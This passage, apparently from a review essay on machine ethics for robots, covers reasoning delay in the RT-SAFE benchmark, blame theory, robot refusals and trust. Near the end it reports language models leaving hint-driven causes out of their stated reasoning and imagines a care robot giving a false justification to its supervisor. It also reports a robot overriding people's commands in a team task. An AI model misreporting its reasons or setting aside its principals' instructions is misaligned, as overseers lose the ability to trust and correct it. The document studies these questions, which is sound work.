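| Collisions per run during thinking | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions per run during actions | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| Runs ended by a vehicle collision | 25 | 17 |

Most of the additional collisions happened while the robot was waiting for the model's answer. Collisions during its actions also nearly doubled, as one would expect if the models were acting on outdated images. Good results in the paused world did not predict good results in the moving one. The model Inkling had the fewest collisions in the paused world, 1.22 per run, but had 36.64 per run when the world kept moving. Claude Fable 5.1 had the fewest in the moving world, 18.94 per run.

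The total of 40.68 overstates the danger, because the simulator can count one long contact many times and its pedestrians follow scripts, whereas most real people would walk around a robot that is standing still. Collisions with vehicles, the most dangerous kind, ended fewer runs in the moving world. The instructions also differed, since only those for the moving world included a warning about delay and advice to be cautious. Even so, a twelvefold increase is too large to dismiss, and a robot that blocks a crowded pavement while it decides what to do is a hazard.

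More reasoning made performance worse overall. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort from the default to a higher setting, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run. Claude Fable 5.1's average response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 8 metres in 5.8 seconds and 73 metres in 51.9 seconds. The robot's average progress per decision rose only from 1.69 to 1.88 metres.

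But the least thinking was not always best either, as the results for Claude Sonnet 5 show:

| Reasoning effort | Seconds per response | Decisions per run | Collisions during thinking | Collisions during actions | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.5 | 80.7 | 13.9 | 24.3 | 38.2 |
| High (the default) | 5.2 | 55.0 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 20.9 |
| Maximum | 24.2 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 1.8 | 46.6 |

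At maximum effort, the model's actions caused very few collisions, so the extra reasoning did improve its decisions, but it took too long. At low effort, the model answered quickly but chose worse actions and needed more of them, so its total reasoning time per run was about the same as at the default setting. Across the eight models, response time multiplied by the number of decisions accounted for 93 percent of the variation in collisions, though that figure is rough because the sample is so small.

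RT-SAFE tests physical safety and traffic rules, not moral dilemmas such as choosing whom to save, so its results can't show how much extra thought would improve a moral decision. The effect of delay does carry over, because a robot that makes a moral decision this way also acts on an old observation and remains exposed to events while it waits. Facts that matter morally can change as quickly as a pedestrian's position. For example, a patient who refused help a minute ago may be calling for it now.

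### Deciding how long to think

A simple invented case shows why a middle setting can be best. A robot has to rescue someone from a smoke-filled building and doesn't know which of two doors leads to them. If it chooses at once, it has a 50 percent chance of being right, and each second of thought halves its chance of error. But each second also reduces the person's chance of surviving until the robot arrives by 5 percentage points. If the robot thinks for *t* seconds, and the person survives only if it picks the right door, the chance of a successful rescue is:

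(1 − 0.5 × 2^(−*t*)) × (1 − 0.05*t*)

| Seconds of thought | Right door | Person can still survive | Successful rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 95% | 71% |
| 3 | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| 5 | 98% | 75% | 74% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50% | 50% |

The robot should think for about three seconds. If it thinks for ten, it will almost certainly choose the right door, but the person will be no more likely to survive than if the robot had tossed a coin at the start.

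The robot needs to have an answer ready at the moment it should stop deliberating. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a program that can give an answer whenever something interrupts it, and usually gives a better one the longer it runs. A route planner, for example, might find a passable route quickly and then use any remaining time to shorten it.

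In ethics, an early answer may be much worse than a later one. A planner might find "swerve into the parked car" in the first few milliseconds, before it has checked whether anyone is inside. Designers can reduce this danger by having the robot check the most serious norms first, so that if it is interrupted, only questions of etiquette are left unchecked. They can also have it start from a tolerable answer, such as braking in its lane.

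The robot must also decide how long to let the program run. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each further computation as an action, worth doing only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the loss from the delay. The robot could calculate this in the case of the two doors because it had figures for how quickly its judgment would improve and how quickly the person's chances would fall. It could learn such figures for familiar tasks, but in an open world it will meet emergencies for which it has none. In practice, designers may have to set a rough limit for each kind of situation, such as a tenth of a second in traffic and several minutes at a bedside.

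Switching to a smaller, faster model would shorten every delay, but some small models are much worse at recognising risks.

### Deciding in advance

If a robot has no time to reason in an emergency, its designers can do the reasoning beforehand. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* that although a self-driving car decides in milliseconds, its decisions can draw on extensive research and debate. A manufacturer could settle the boy's case years earlier with a rule that the car always brakes in its lane and never swerves towards a place where someone might be. The car would then not have to compare two lives in half a second. But any bias in the rule could be repeated in millions of cars.

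The rule also wouldn't suit some situations in an open world, such as when the car is heading for a crowd and the only other place to go is a van that looks empty.

Training can also move the work to an earlier stage. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on routes driven by a program that could read pedestrians' speeds directly from the simulator, and then on the model's own attempts. On two new maps, with a fixed delay of three seconds, the trained model reached the destination in 87.5 percent of runs, compared with 25 percent before training. Its collisions per 100 metres fell from 17.8 to 2.0. The test covered only 16 routes in the least crowded setting, but it shows that a model can learn to allow for its own delay.

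The training also fixed some moral priorities in advance. The model earned 1 point for every metre of progress and 100 for arriving, and lost 10 for each collision during an action, so ten metres of progress offset one such collision. Those numbers may be harmless in a simulation, but a company that trained a real delivery robot this way would have decided how much progress makes up for bumping into a person, and few pedestrians would know about it.

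### A fast layer under a slow one

Designers can also give a robot two systems that run at different speeds. In Winfield and colleagues' robot A, a basic controller handled movement and obstacle avoidance ten times per second, while simulations ran twice per second and changed the robot's choice of action when necessary. A could drive normally without the simulations. RT-SAFE was designed without a fast layer to revise the model's choices, so its results probably overstate the danger from robots that have one. Xu and colleagues mention several recent systems that combine a slow model with a more responsive controller.

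In an emergency, the fast layer acts first and may be the only one that acts in time. A robot with an excellent moral reasoner can therefore behave like an implicit ethical agent when the stakes are highest. The two layers can also conflict. A saved H by driving into H's path, which it could not have done if its fast layer had always kept it a metre away from everyone.

The slow layer can be most useful before the emergency. If the car detects children playing with a ball near the road, it has several seconds to reason about what might happen and can slow down to 30 kilometres per hour. With the same brakes, it could then spend half a second reasoning after the boy appeared and still stop in about 8.5 metres, short of where he is. Slowing down early follows Marcus's advice to prevent conflicts, but the car will often slow down for children who stay on the pavement.

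### When stopping is not safe

A robot that runs out of time needs a default action, and designers often choose stopping. This works for a robot vacuum in an empty room, but not for an aircraft in flight or a care robot halfway through lifting a patient out of bed. Scheutz's warehouse robot hurt a worker because it stopped. In RT-SAFE, about 84 percent of the collisions in the moving world happened while the robot was waiting for the model's output.

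Pulling over can be dangerous too. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. The car should have stayed where it was, although getting out of the traffic is a sensible default after most crashes. Cruise recalled the software the following month.

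A default can also last too long. Xu and colleagues trained one version of their small model only to imitate the expert program. At some crossings, this version rated waiting slightly above walking every time, so it waited indefinitely. Like A, it needed a way to break a near-tie. It reached the destination in only 34.4 percent of runs when it always took its top-rated action, but in 87.5 percent when it chose at random according to its ratings.

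Stopping is safe only if the robot can stay where it is without harming anyone until something changes or help arrives. Designers could identify the points in each task where this is true. A robot lifting a patient can safely stop before the lift begins and after the patient is back on a firm surface, but not in between. It should therefore deliberate before the lift, and start only if it expects to be able to finish or reverse it. Likewise, a delivery robot should deliberate on the kerb before it starts to cross the road.

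### What hurry does to people's judgment

If people judged very differently under time pressure, designers would have to decide whether a robot should act like a hurried person or a reflective one. Greene's theory predicts such a difference because it holds that people quickly react with emotion against harming someone, and need time and effort to override that reaction to save more lives.

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested this with 67 psychology students. Some had at most eight seconds to answer after reading each dilemma, while the others had to think for three minutes. In dilemmas about directly harming one person as a means to save others, such as throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat, 52 percent of the hurried answers rejected the harm, compared with 31 percent of the slow ones. They found no significant difference in other kinds of dilemma. A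 second experiment, in which they simply told 80 students to answer quickly or to take their time, gave almost the same result.

The studies were small, and the students had already spent nearly half a minute reading each dilemma before the clock started. The results could also have another explanation, since *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* notes that people in such experiments may tend to say "no" to a difficult question when they are short of time.

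Later research has mostly found smaller effects or none. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) found that time pressure had no effect on the moral judgments of over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) found the opposite of what the theory predicts. Among 119 Japanese students, 52.9 percent of quick judgments favoured sacrificing one person to save more people, compared with 43.7 percent after deliberation and 37 percent after a group discussion.

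*Intuitive deontology* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 139 studies that used various methods to make people rely on intuition or reflection. It found a small overall effect in the direction Greene's theory predicts, with an odds ratio of 1.18. At that ratio, if half of people would follow the rule against harm after reflection, about 54 percent would do so intuitively. Suter and Hertwig found a much larger difference of 21 points.

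Most of these experiments use dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, a choice that care robots and delivery robots will rarely face. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) instead used everyday situations in which participants could interrupt an important task to help someone in danger or carry on with it. The 150 participants chose to help more often when they had three seconds or less to decide. However, they only had to press a key, and they gave up nothing by choosing to help.

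Hurry may also make people's judgments less reliable without biasing them in one direction. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey about self-driving cars, cites evidence that decisions become less consistent under time pressure and that an algorithm is then preferable to a human. In experiments reported in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, hurried people punished uncooperative partners less and were less selective about whom they punished.

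Designers can therefore base a robot's prepared responses on people's reflective judgments rather than their hurried ones, because the two differ little on average and the reflective ones are probably more consistent. Scheutz also notes that human drivers have to consider their own survival, whereas a car with nobody in it can disregard its own destruction.

### Excusing hurried mistakes

Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro reported in 2013 that people judged someone who made an immoral decision quickly more harshly than someone who made it slowly, and thought better of someone who made a moral decision quickly. According to Bellitto's *Replication of Study* (2024), they suggested that a quick decision seems more certain and so reveals more about a person's motives. But speed reveals less about someone who had to hurry, so people might be more forgiving of a driver with half a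 second to react.

The law in many American states makes an allowance of this kind. Under the "sudden emergency" doctrine, courts compare a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same emergency, not with what seems best in hindsight. The doctrine does not protect people who caused the emergency.

A self-driving car could qualify for similar leniency if the boy appeared without warning, since no car could have gathered all the facts in time. Its manufacturer has a weaker excuse, because the engineers had years to decide how the car should respond when a child runs into the road, how fast it should drive past children with a ball, and how long it should spend computing before it brakes.

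## Justifying decisions to people, and whether people accept moral robots

People who break a norm often give excuses, such as lack of time, and robots that make moral decisions will need to justify themselves too. When norms conflict, even the best decision can leave someone with a reasonable complaint. If the care robot gives the painkiller, the supervisor can object that nobody approved it, and if it withholds the drug, the patient can object to hours of needless pain. No decision procedure can prevent both complaints, so the robot has to be able to explain its choice to whoever objects.

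How well it answers will affect whether people accept it, and Scheutz's ninth question is how researchers could find out whether they will.

### How people decide whom to blame

People handle such complaints through blame and justification. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish blaming a person from judging an act wrong. Someone can call an act wrong without being able to explain why, but it would be socially unacceptable to say that a man deserves blame and then admit to having no idea why, because blame can damage him. Blame therefore needs warrant, their term for grounds that other people can check. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the theory, adds that communities set standards for what counts as evidence.

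Their "path model" treats these grounds as answers to a series of questions:

1. Did an event violate a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, people may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. The agent must also be able to understand and follow norms, which is why people don't blame infants.
3. Did the agent do it intentionally? In the ordinary sense of the word, this requires a desire, a belief, an intention, skill and awareness.
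4. If it was intentional, what were the agent's reasons? Good reasons reduce the blame, and selfish or vengeful ones increase it.
5. If it was unintentional, should the agent have prevented it, and could it have? The agent must have been able to foresee the event as well as stop it.

The last two questions are alternatives, but the care robot may have to answer both, because the supervisor could complain both that it intentionally gave the drug and that it unintentionally lost the connection.

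| Question | What the robot must represent | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was a norm violated? | Its norms and the context | Nobody had approved the dose |
| Did the robot cause it? | Which changes its own actions produced | It handed over the drug |
| Was it intentional? | Its goals and plans, and any departures from them | It planned to give the drug, but not to lose the connection |
| What were its reasons? | The considerations that decided the matter | The pain was severe and the drug was known to be safe |
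| Should it have prevented the lost connection? | The duties of its role | It was responsible for charging its transmitter |
| Could it have? | What it could have foreseen and done instead | It had a low-battery warning the evening before |

With these answers, the supervisor could accept the robot's reasons for giving the drug and still blame it for neglecting the transmitter. A record of the robot's decisions, like the one the DIARC Action Manager keeps, would cover most rows of the table. But for the last row, the robot must work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Malle and Scheutz expect this to be extremely difficult unless designers restrict the causes and norms the robot considers.

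The evidence for the model is uneven. Many experiments have found that people blame intentional violations more than unintentional ones, and children make this distinction by about the age of five. Few have tested the effect of obligation directly, because most use stories in which the agent obviously had one. Critics also doubt that people always follow the path. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that people who blame victims may be an exception to standard models of blame. Malle and his co-authors can partly explain such cases, since people who dwell on what a victim could have done differently come to see the crime as more preventable. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that the process may run in both directions and repeat, so a judgment of blame could also change what someone thinks caused the event. A robot might then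 have to explain itself to someone who has already decided it was at fault. It would still need an answer to each question, but people might not ask them in order.

The theory also bears on how people divide blame between a robot and its makers. Malle and colleagues discuss a 1981 experiment by Frank Fincham and Thomas Shultz about a prankster who hides someone's ring. If the prankster accidentally drops it down the drain, participants rate his or her blame at 7.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. If the prankster puts it in a shampoo bottle and a second person deliberately flushes it away, the prankster's blame falls to 5.6. If the second person loses the ring by accident and the prankster could have foreseen this, the rating is 7.2. By analogy, a manufacturer might escape some blame if people think the robot made its own choice, but would escape much less if the choice was a foreseeable mistake.

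### Explaining a broken norm

A robot can explain its behaviour without justifying it, for example by saying "I gave you the drug because you asked for it." To justify giving it, the robot would have to claim that relieving severe pain mattered more than waiting for approval of a drug already known to be safe. Malle and Elizabeth Phillips reported in 2023 that a robot's justifications reduced people's moral criticism and preserved their trust, while its explanations did not.

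In 2019, Kasenberg, Scheutz and colleagues described a program that generates justifications from a robot's temporal-logic rules. A user can ask what the rules are, which ones the robot broke, and why. To answer a "why" question, the program compares what the robot did with what the user thinks it should have done, and identifies the more important rule that the alternative would have broken. For example, the care robot could tell its supervisor that waiting for permission would have left severe pain untreated.

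This answer reflects how the robot made the decision, because the program uses the same rules for both. The answer can still be a poor justification, since the supervisor may think the rules are in the wrong order. But the disagreement would then be about the robot's real priorities, which the supervisor could change.

### Refusing a command

Sometimes the robot should object before anyone breaks a norm. Briggs and Scheutz proposed five conditions that a command should meet before a robot accepts it. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) presents them as questions: whether the robot knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now given its other goals, whether its role obliges it to obey this person, and whether obeying would violate a norm. If a condition fails, that failure is the robot's reason for refusing.

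The fourth condition would stop a care-home robot from following any stranger who says "follow me". The fifth would stop a construction robot from tearing a plank off the neighbour's fence when asked for one more. The patient's request for the painkiller meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth. The robot can then tell the patient that approval is missing, which is more useful than just saying "I can't do that".

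How the robot words its refusal matters too. In an experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, 58 people watched videos of a humanoid robot, Pepper, teaching two players the game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot responded with either a gentle question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke that the request was wrong.

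Participants thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the hint, and only this pairing clearly made them like the robot less. They thought the gentle question was not harsh enough for the wallet, but the evidence for this was weaker. A robot that isn't sure how serious a request is should therefore probably err on the gentle side. However, participants watched short videos of other people being refused, and someone in pain might take even a gentle refusal badly.

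Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot use the theory of blame to choose its words. It would estimate how much blame it would deserve for obeying a request, how much the person deserves for making it, how much of that blame its social position allows it to express, and how much blame it would receive for refusing. People are likely to see robots as low in status, so Malle and Scheutz recommend that robots hold back some of their moral criticism unless safety is at stake.

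### Questions that weaken a norm

A robot can do moral harm just by asking a clarifying question. Robots that understand speech often ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before the rest of their software has checked whether the request is permissible. In *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) gives the example of a robot told to punch "the student". It asks whether the person means Alice or Bob, and when the answer is Alice, it refuses because punching her is forbidden, which leaves open whether it would punch Bob. People normally assume that a question is relevant to what happens next, so asking which student to punch implies a willingness to punch one of them.

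Jackson tested the effect in two experiments. In the first, 60 people read about a robot in front of two important laboratory computers. Some read that it was told to inspect "the computer," and others that it was told to destroy "the computer." In both versions, the robot asked which one. In the second experiment, 58 people watched videos of a real robot, and the destructive command was to knock a computer over. Participants rated how permissible the destructive act was before and after the exchange, and how permissible they thought the robot considered it.

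After the destructive command and the question, both ratings rose much more than in the control group. In the video experiment, the difference was large, about one standard deviation for each rating. The data on participants' own views were about 310 times more probable if the question had an effect than if it had none. People became more accepting of the damage even though the robot had not damaged anything or agreed to do so.

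It is less clear that their morals had changed. They may have inferred that these particular computers were expendable, since the person giving the order seemed to work there and the robot didn't object. Jackson claims only that the norm weakened within that setting, and leaves open how long the effect lasts and whether it spreads. Even a local effect could matter in patient care. If a patient asks for "my pills" and the robot replies "the white ones or the blue ones?", the robot has suggested that the patient is allowed to take one of them.

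Jackson also developed and tested an algorithm that fixes the problem by using moral reasoning when choosing clarifying questions. With this algorithm, the care robot would first check whether each possible meaning of the request was forbidden. If all of them were, it would refuse without asking which one the patient meant. The gentle question about the wallet, by contrast, neither implied that the robot would comply nor changed how permissible people thought the request was.

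### Living with a robot that disobeys

Scheutz's laboratory began studying acceptance before he listed the nine questions. In 2009, Paul Schermerhorn and Scheutz had people work with a robot on a team task. In one condition, the robot could make its own decisions to serve the team's goal, even if this meant not following the person's commands. People accepted this, saw the autonomous robot more as a member of the team, and found it easier to work with. But the robot was helping them do what they already wanted to do, whereas a robot with moral objections may stop them. Schermerhorn and Scheutz found in a follow-up, *Disentangling the Effects of Robot Affect, Embodiment, and Autonomy*, that a robot's autonomy, expression of emotion and physical presence affect people in combination, so results for one robot may not hold for another.

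In an experiment Briggs and Scheutz reported in 2014, participants watched a small humanoid robot, Nao, finish building a tower of red cans. They then told it to knock over that tower and others of different colours. It knocked over the others when asked, but protested when told to knock over the red one. If the person insisted, it showed signs of distress. After three repeated requests, it obeyed.

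When the robot first protested, nearly everyone who still had other towers left sent it to a different one. Most of those who came back to the red tower tried again, but according to Briggs and colleagues, between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. The effect appeared whether or not the protesting robot had built the tower, whether or not it looked human, and whether it spoke or used text.

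A robot's protest can change what people do, but it's harder to say why. Participants might have respected the objection, pitied the robot or suspected a fault. An experimenter was secretly controlling the robot, so its protests didn't come from any moral reasoning of its own. The same show of distress would have been just as effective in defence of a tower that nobody cared about.

### Blame for people and for robots

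Most research on how people judge robots' moral decisions uses written stories. In 2015, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues published the first comparison of moral judgments about a human and a robot in the same dilemma, based on two online experiments with 316 people. A repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train carrying four miners towards a wall. Switching the train to a side track would save them but kill a miner working there. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so.

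Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found the difference in blame again in three more studies. People blamed the robot more for doing nothing than for switching the train, and the human more for switching it. This pattern appeared when people saw a picture of a mechanical-looking robot but not when they saw a humanoid one. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, used a national security dilemma and found that people applied the same norms to humans and artificial agents but still blamed them to different degrees.

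An earlier Japanese study had not found the American pattern of blame, but its methods differed in several ways. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) therefore gave a careful translation of the mining story to people in Japan, 503 of whom gave usable answers. They then ran a second experiment in both countries at once. The Japanese and American participants differed somewhat in the norms they applied to robots, but both groups blamed the robot more than the human for failing to intervene.

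Japanese and American participants also differed in how often they refused to treat the robot as a moral agent, for example by calling it just a machine or blaming its programmers. In the first Japanese experiment, 39 of the 240 people who read about the robot (16.3 percent) did this, compared with an average of 32 percent in three American studies. Researchers usually exclude these people when they compare blame, so the results describe only people who are already willing to blame a robot and leave out up to a third of the public.

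The largest set of evidence appeared in *Cognition* in 2025, when Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported 13 studies with 7,670 participants. People applied broadly similar norms to humans and robots in these dilemmas, which casts doubt on the 2015 finding that people expect robots more than humans to make the sacrifice. The difference in blame held up in one case, where people blamed humans less than robots for refusing to sacrifice one person. People may make allowances for humans because they can imagine how terrible the choice would be, but the studies gave only mixed support for this explanation.

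### Machines that decide about patients

People seem to want the robot in the mine to act, but medical cases point the other way. In experiments reported by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues in 2023, about 2,000 people read about a nurse ordered by a doctor to medicate an unwilling patient by force. They were less accepting of a robot nurse who carried out the order than of a human nurse who did, and they preferred nurses who disobeyed, whether robot or human. In 2025, Laakasuo and another team reported eight experiments on end-of-life decisions with 5,837 people. Participants approved less when an AI doctor withdrew life support than when a human doctor did. The difference disappeared when the doctor continued life support or actively ended the patient's life at the patient's request.

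| Decision | How people judged the machine, compared with a human |
|---|---|
| Letting four people die to avoid killing one | More blame |
| Medicating an unwilling patient by force | Less acceptable |
| Withdrawing life support | Less approval |
| Continuing life support | About the same |
| Ending a patient's life at the patient's request | About the same |

The results don't show a consistent preference for robots that act or for robots that do nothing. In the medical cases, the patient's wishes seem to matter. If so, people might be fairly sympathetic to the care robot if it gave a painkiller to a patient who had asked for it. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested a robot that broke a rule about permission in order to relieve pain.

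Other research suggests that people would prefer machines not to make such decisions at all. In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. The aversion was related to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel, and it persisted even when the decisions turned out well. Limiting the machine to an advisory role or making it seem more expert showed some promise for reducing the aversion, but it was hard to remove. Laakasuo's team found that an advisory role didn't help. People approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI was involved, whether it made the decision or only recommended it.

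In 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found a similar result in four studies of moral advice with 2,604 people. Participants trusted artificial advisers less than human ones. Even those who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser more in future than with a human one.

People can, however, prefer a machine's moral advice when they don't know where it came from. Danica Dillion, Gray and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice on the same dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This result is compatible with the studies that labelled the advisers if people dislike the idea of a machine making moral judgments but are impressed by what it writes. A robot can't hide that it is a machine, so those studies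 are the better guide to how people would first react to it.

### Accepting, trusting and being right to trust

Scheutz's question about acceptance combines three questions that need different evidence: whether people will let a robot make moral decisions, or put up with it when it does; whether they will rely on those decisions without checking them; and whether they should rely on them in that way.

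People can accept a machine without trusting it, as many drivers do with speed cameras. They can also trust a machine that doesn't deserve it. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. Some of them might well have said beforehand that they would never trust a robot in a fire.

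Blame is a poor measure of acceptance or trust. A supervisor may blame the care robot for one unapproved dose but keep using it, just as managers often keep good employees after a mistake. Blaming a robot even implies a kind of acceptance, since people who see it as a mere tool blame someone else. In a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, a humanoid robot wrongly denied people a small prize, and about two thirds of them held it at least partly accountable.

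Written stories also describe robots that work perfectly and that participants will never meet again. First reactions may not last. Malle and Scheutz mention a robot in a childcare centre that toddlers at first treated very differently from other children, but as a peer after a few months. To learn whether families will accept a care robot, researchers would have to leave it with them for months, let it refuse some requests and break some rules, and then find out who still wants it. They could measure trust by how often the robot's supervisor checks its decisions.

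Neither measure would show whether the robot's decisions were good. To find that out, researchers would have to test the robot itself, for example by changing one morally relevant detail of a situation at a time. The results might not match the robot's popularity, especially if part of its job is to refuse people what they want.

### Convincing reasons for bad decisions

A robot's ability to justify itself may lead people to trust it too much. Among people, social skill and moral understanding usually develop together, so someone who can discuss a dilemma sensibly can probably also recognise one. Jackson points out that robots can have social skill without moral understanding, and warns that people may then trust them in situations they are not equipped to handle. In 2021, Briggs and colleagues argued against letting purely neural language models phrase refusals, because GPT-3 and similar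 models produced fluent text whether or not it was accurate or moral. Models have become far more capable since then, so they make fewer mistakes but also justify those mistakes more convincingly.

An explanation can gain people's trust without being informative. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a program that recommended meals to 30 people. Some got real explanations, some got "placebic" ones that conveyed no information, and some got none. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The sample was very small and the task involved no moral dilemma, but the result suggests that asking users whether they trust a robot's explanations is a poor way to test those explanations.

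Language models can also leave out what determined their answers when they explain them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Those models are now old, and current ones may differ. A care robot with the same weakness could give the drug because of how the patient phrased the request, but tell the supervisor it did so because the pain was severe.

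The more often the robot could produce a convincing justification for a bad decision, the less such a justification should reassure the supervisor. Suppose 90 percent of the robot's decisions are sound, and the supervisor is convinced by its justifications for 95 percent of the sound decisions and 30 percent of the unsound ones. A convincing justification then raises the probability that a decision was sound from 90 to about 97 percent. But if the robot is so fluent that it convinces the supervisor 95 percent of the time whether or not the decision was sound, the probability stays at 90 percent.

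People have a similar problem with one another. Malle and colleagues accept that someone who blames another person may be mistaken, make up reasons or lie, but point out that the community can check the facts. A robot's makers could make its justifications easier to check than a person's. They could have the robot record the norms and facts it uses as it decides, and use the language model only to put that record into words. The supervisor could then compare the robot's account with the record, and rerun the decision with mild instead of severe pain to see whether the robot still gives the drug.

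Checking the record of a decision works best when the robot decides using an explicit set of norms, as in Kasenberg's program. If a language model makes the decision, the record may only be fluent text, and rerunning the decision is the better check. The patient can't do either from bed, so whoever supplies the robot has to arrange for someone to check its decisions, including the ones nobody complains about.
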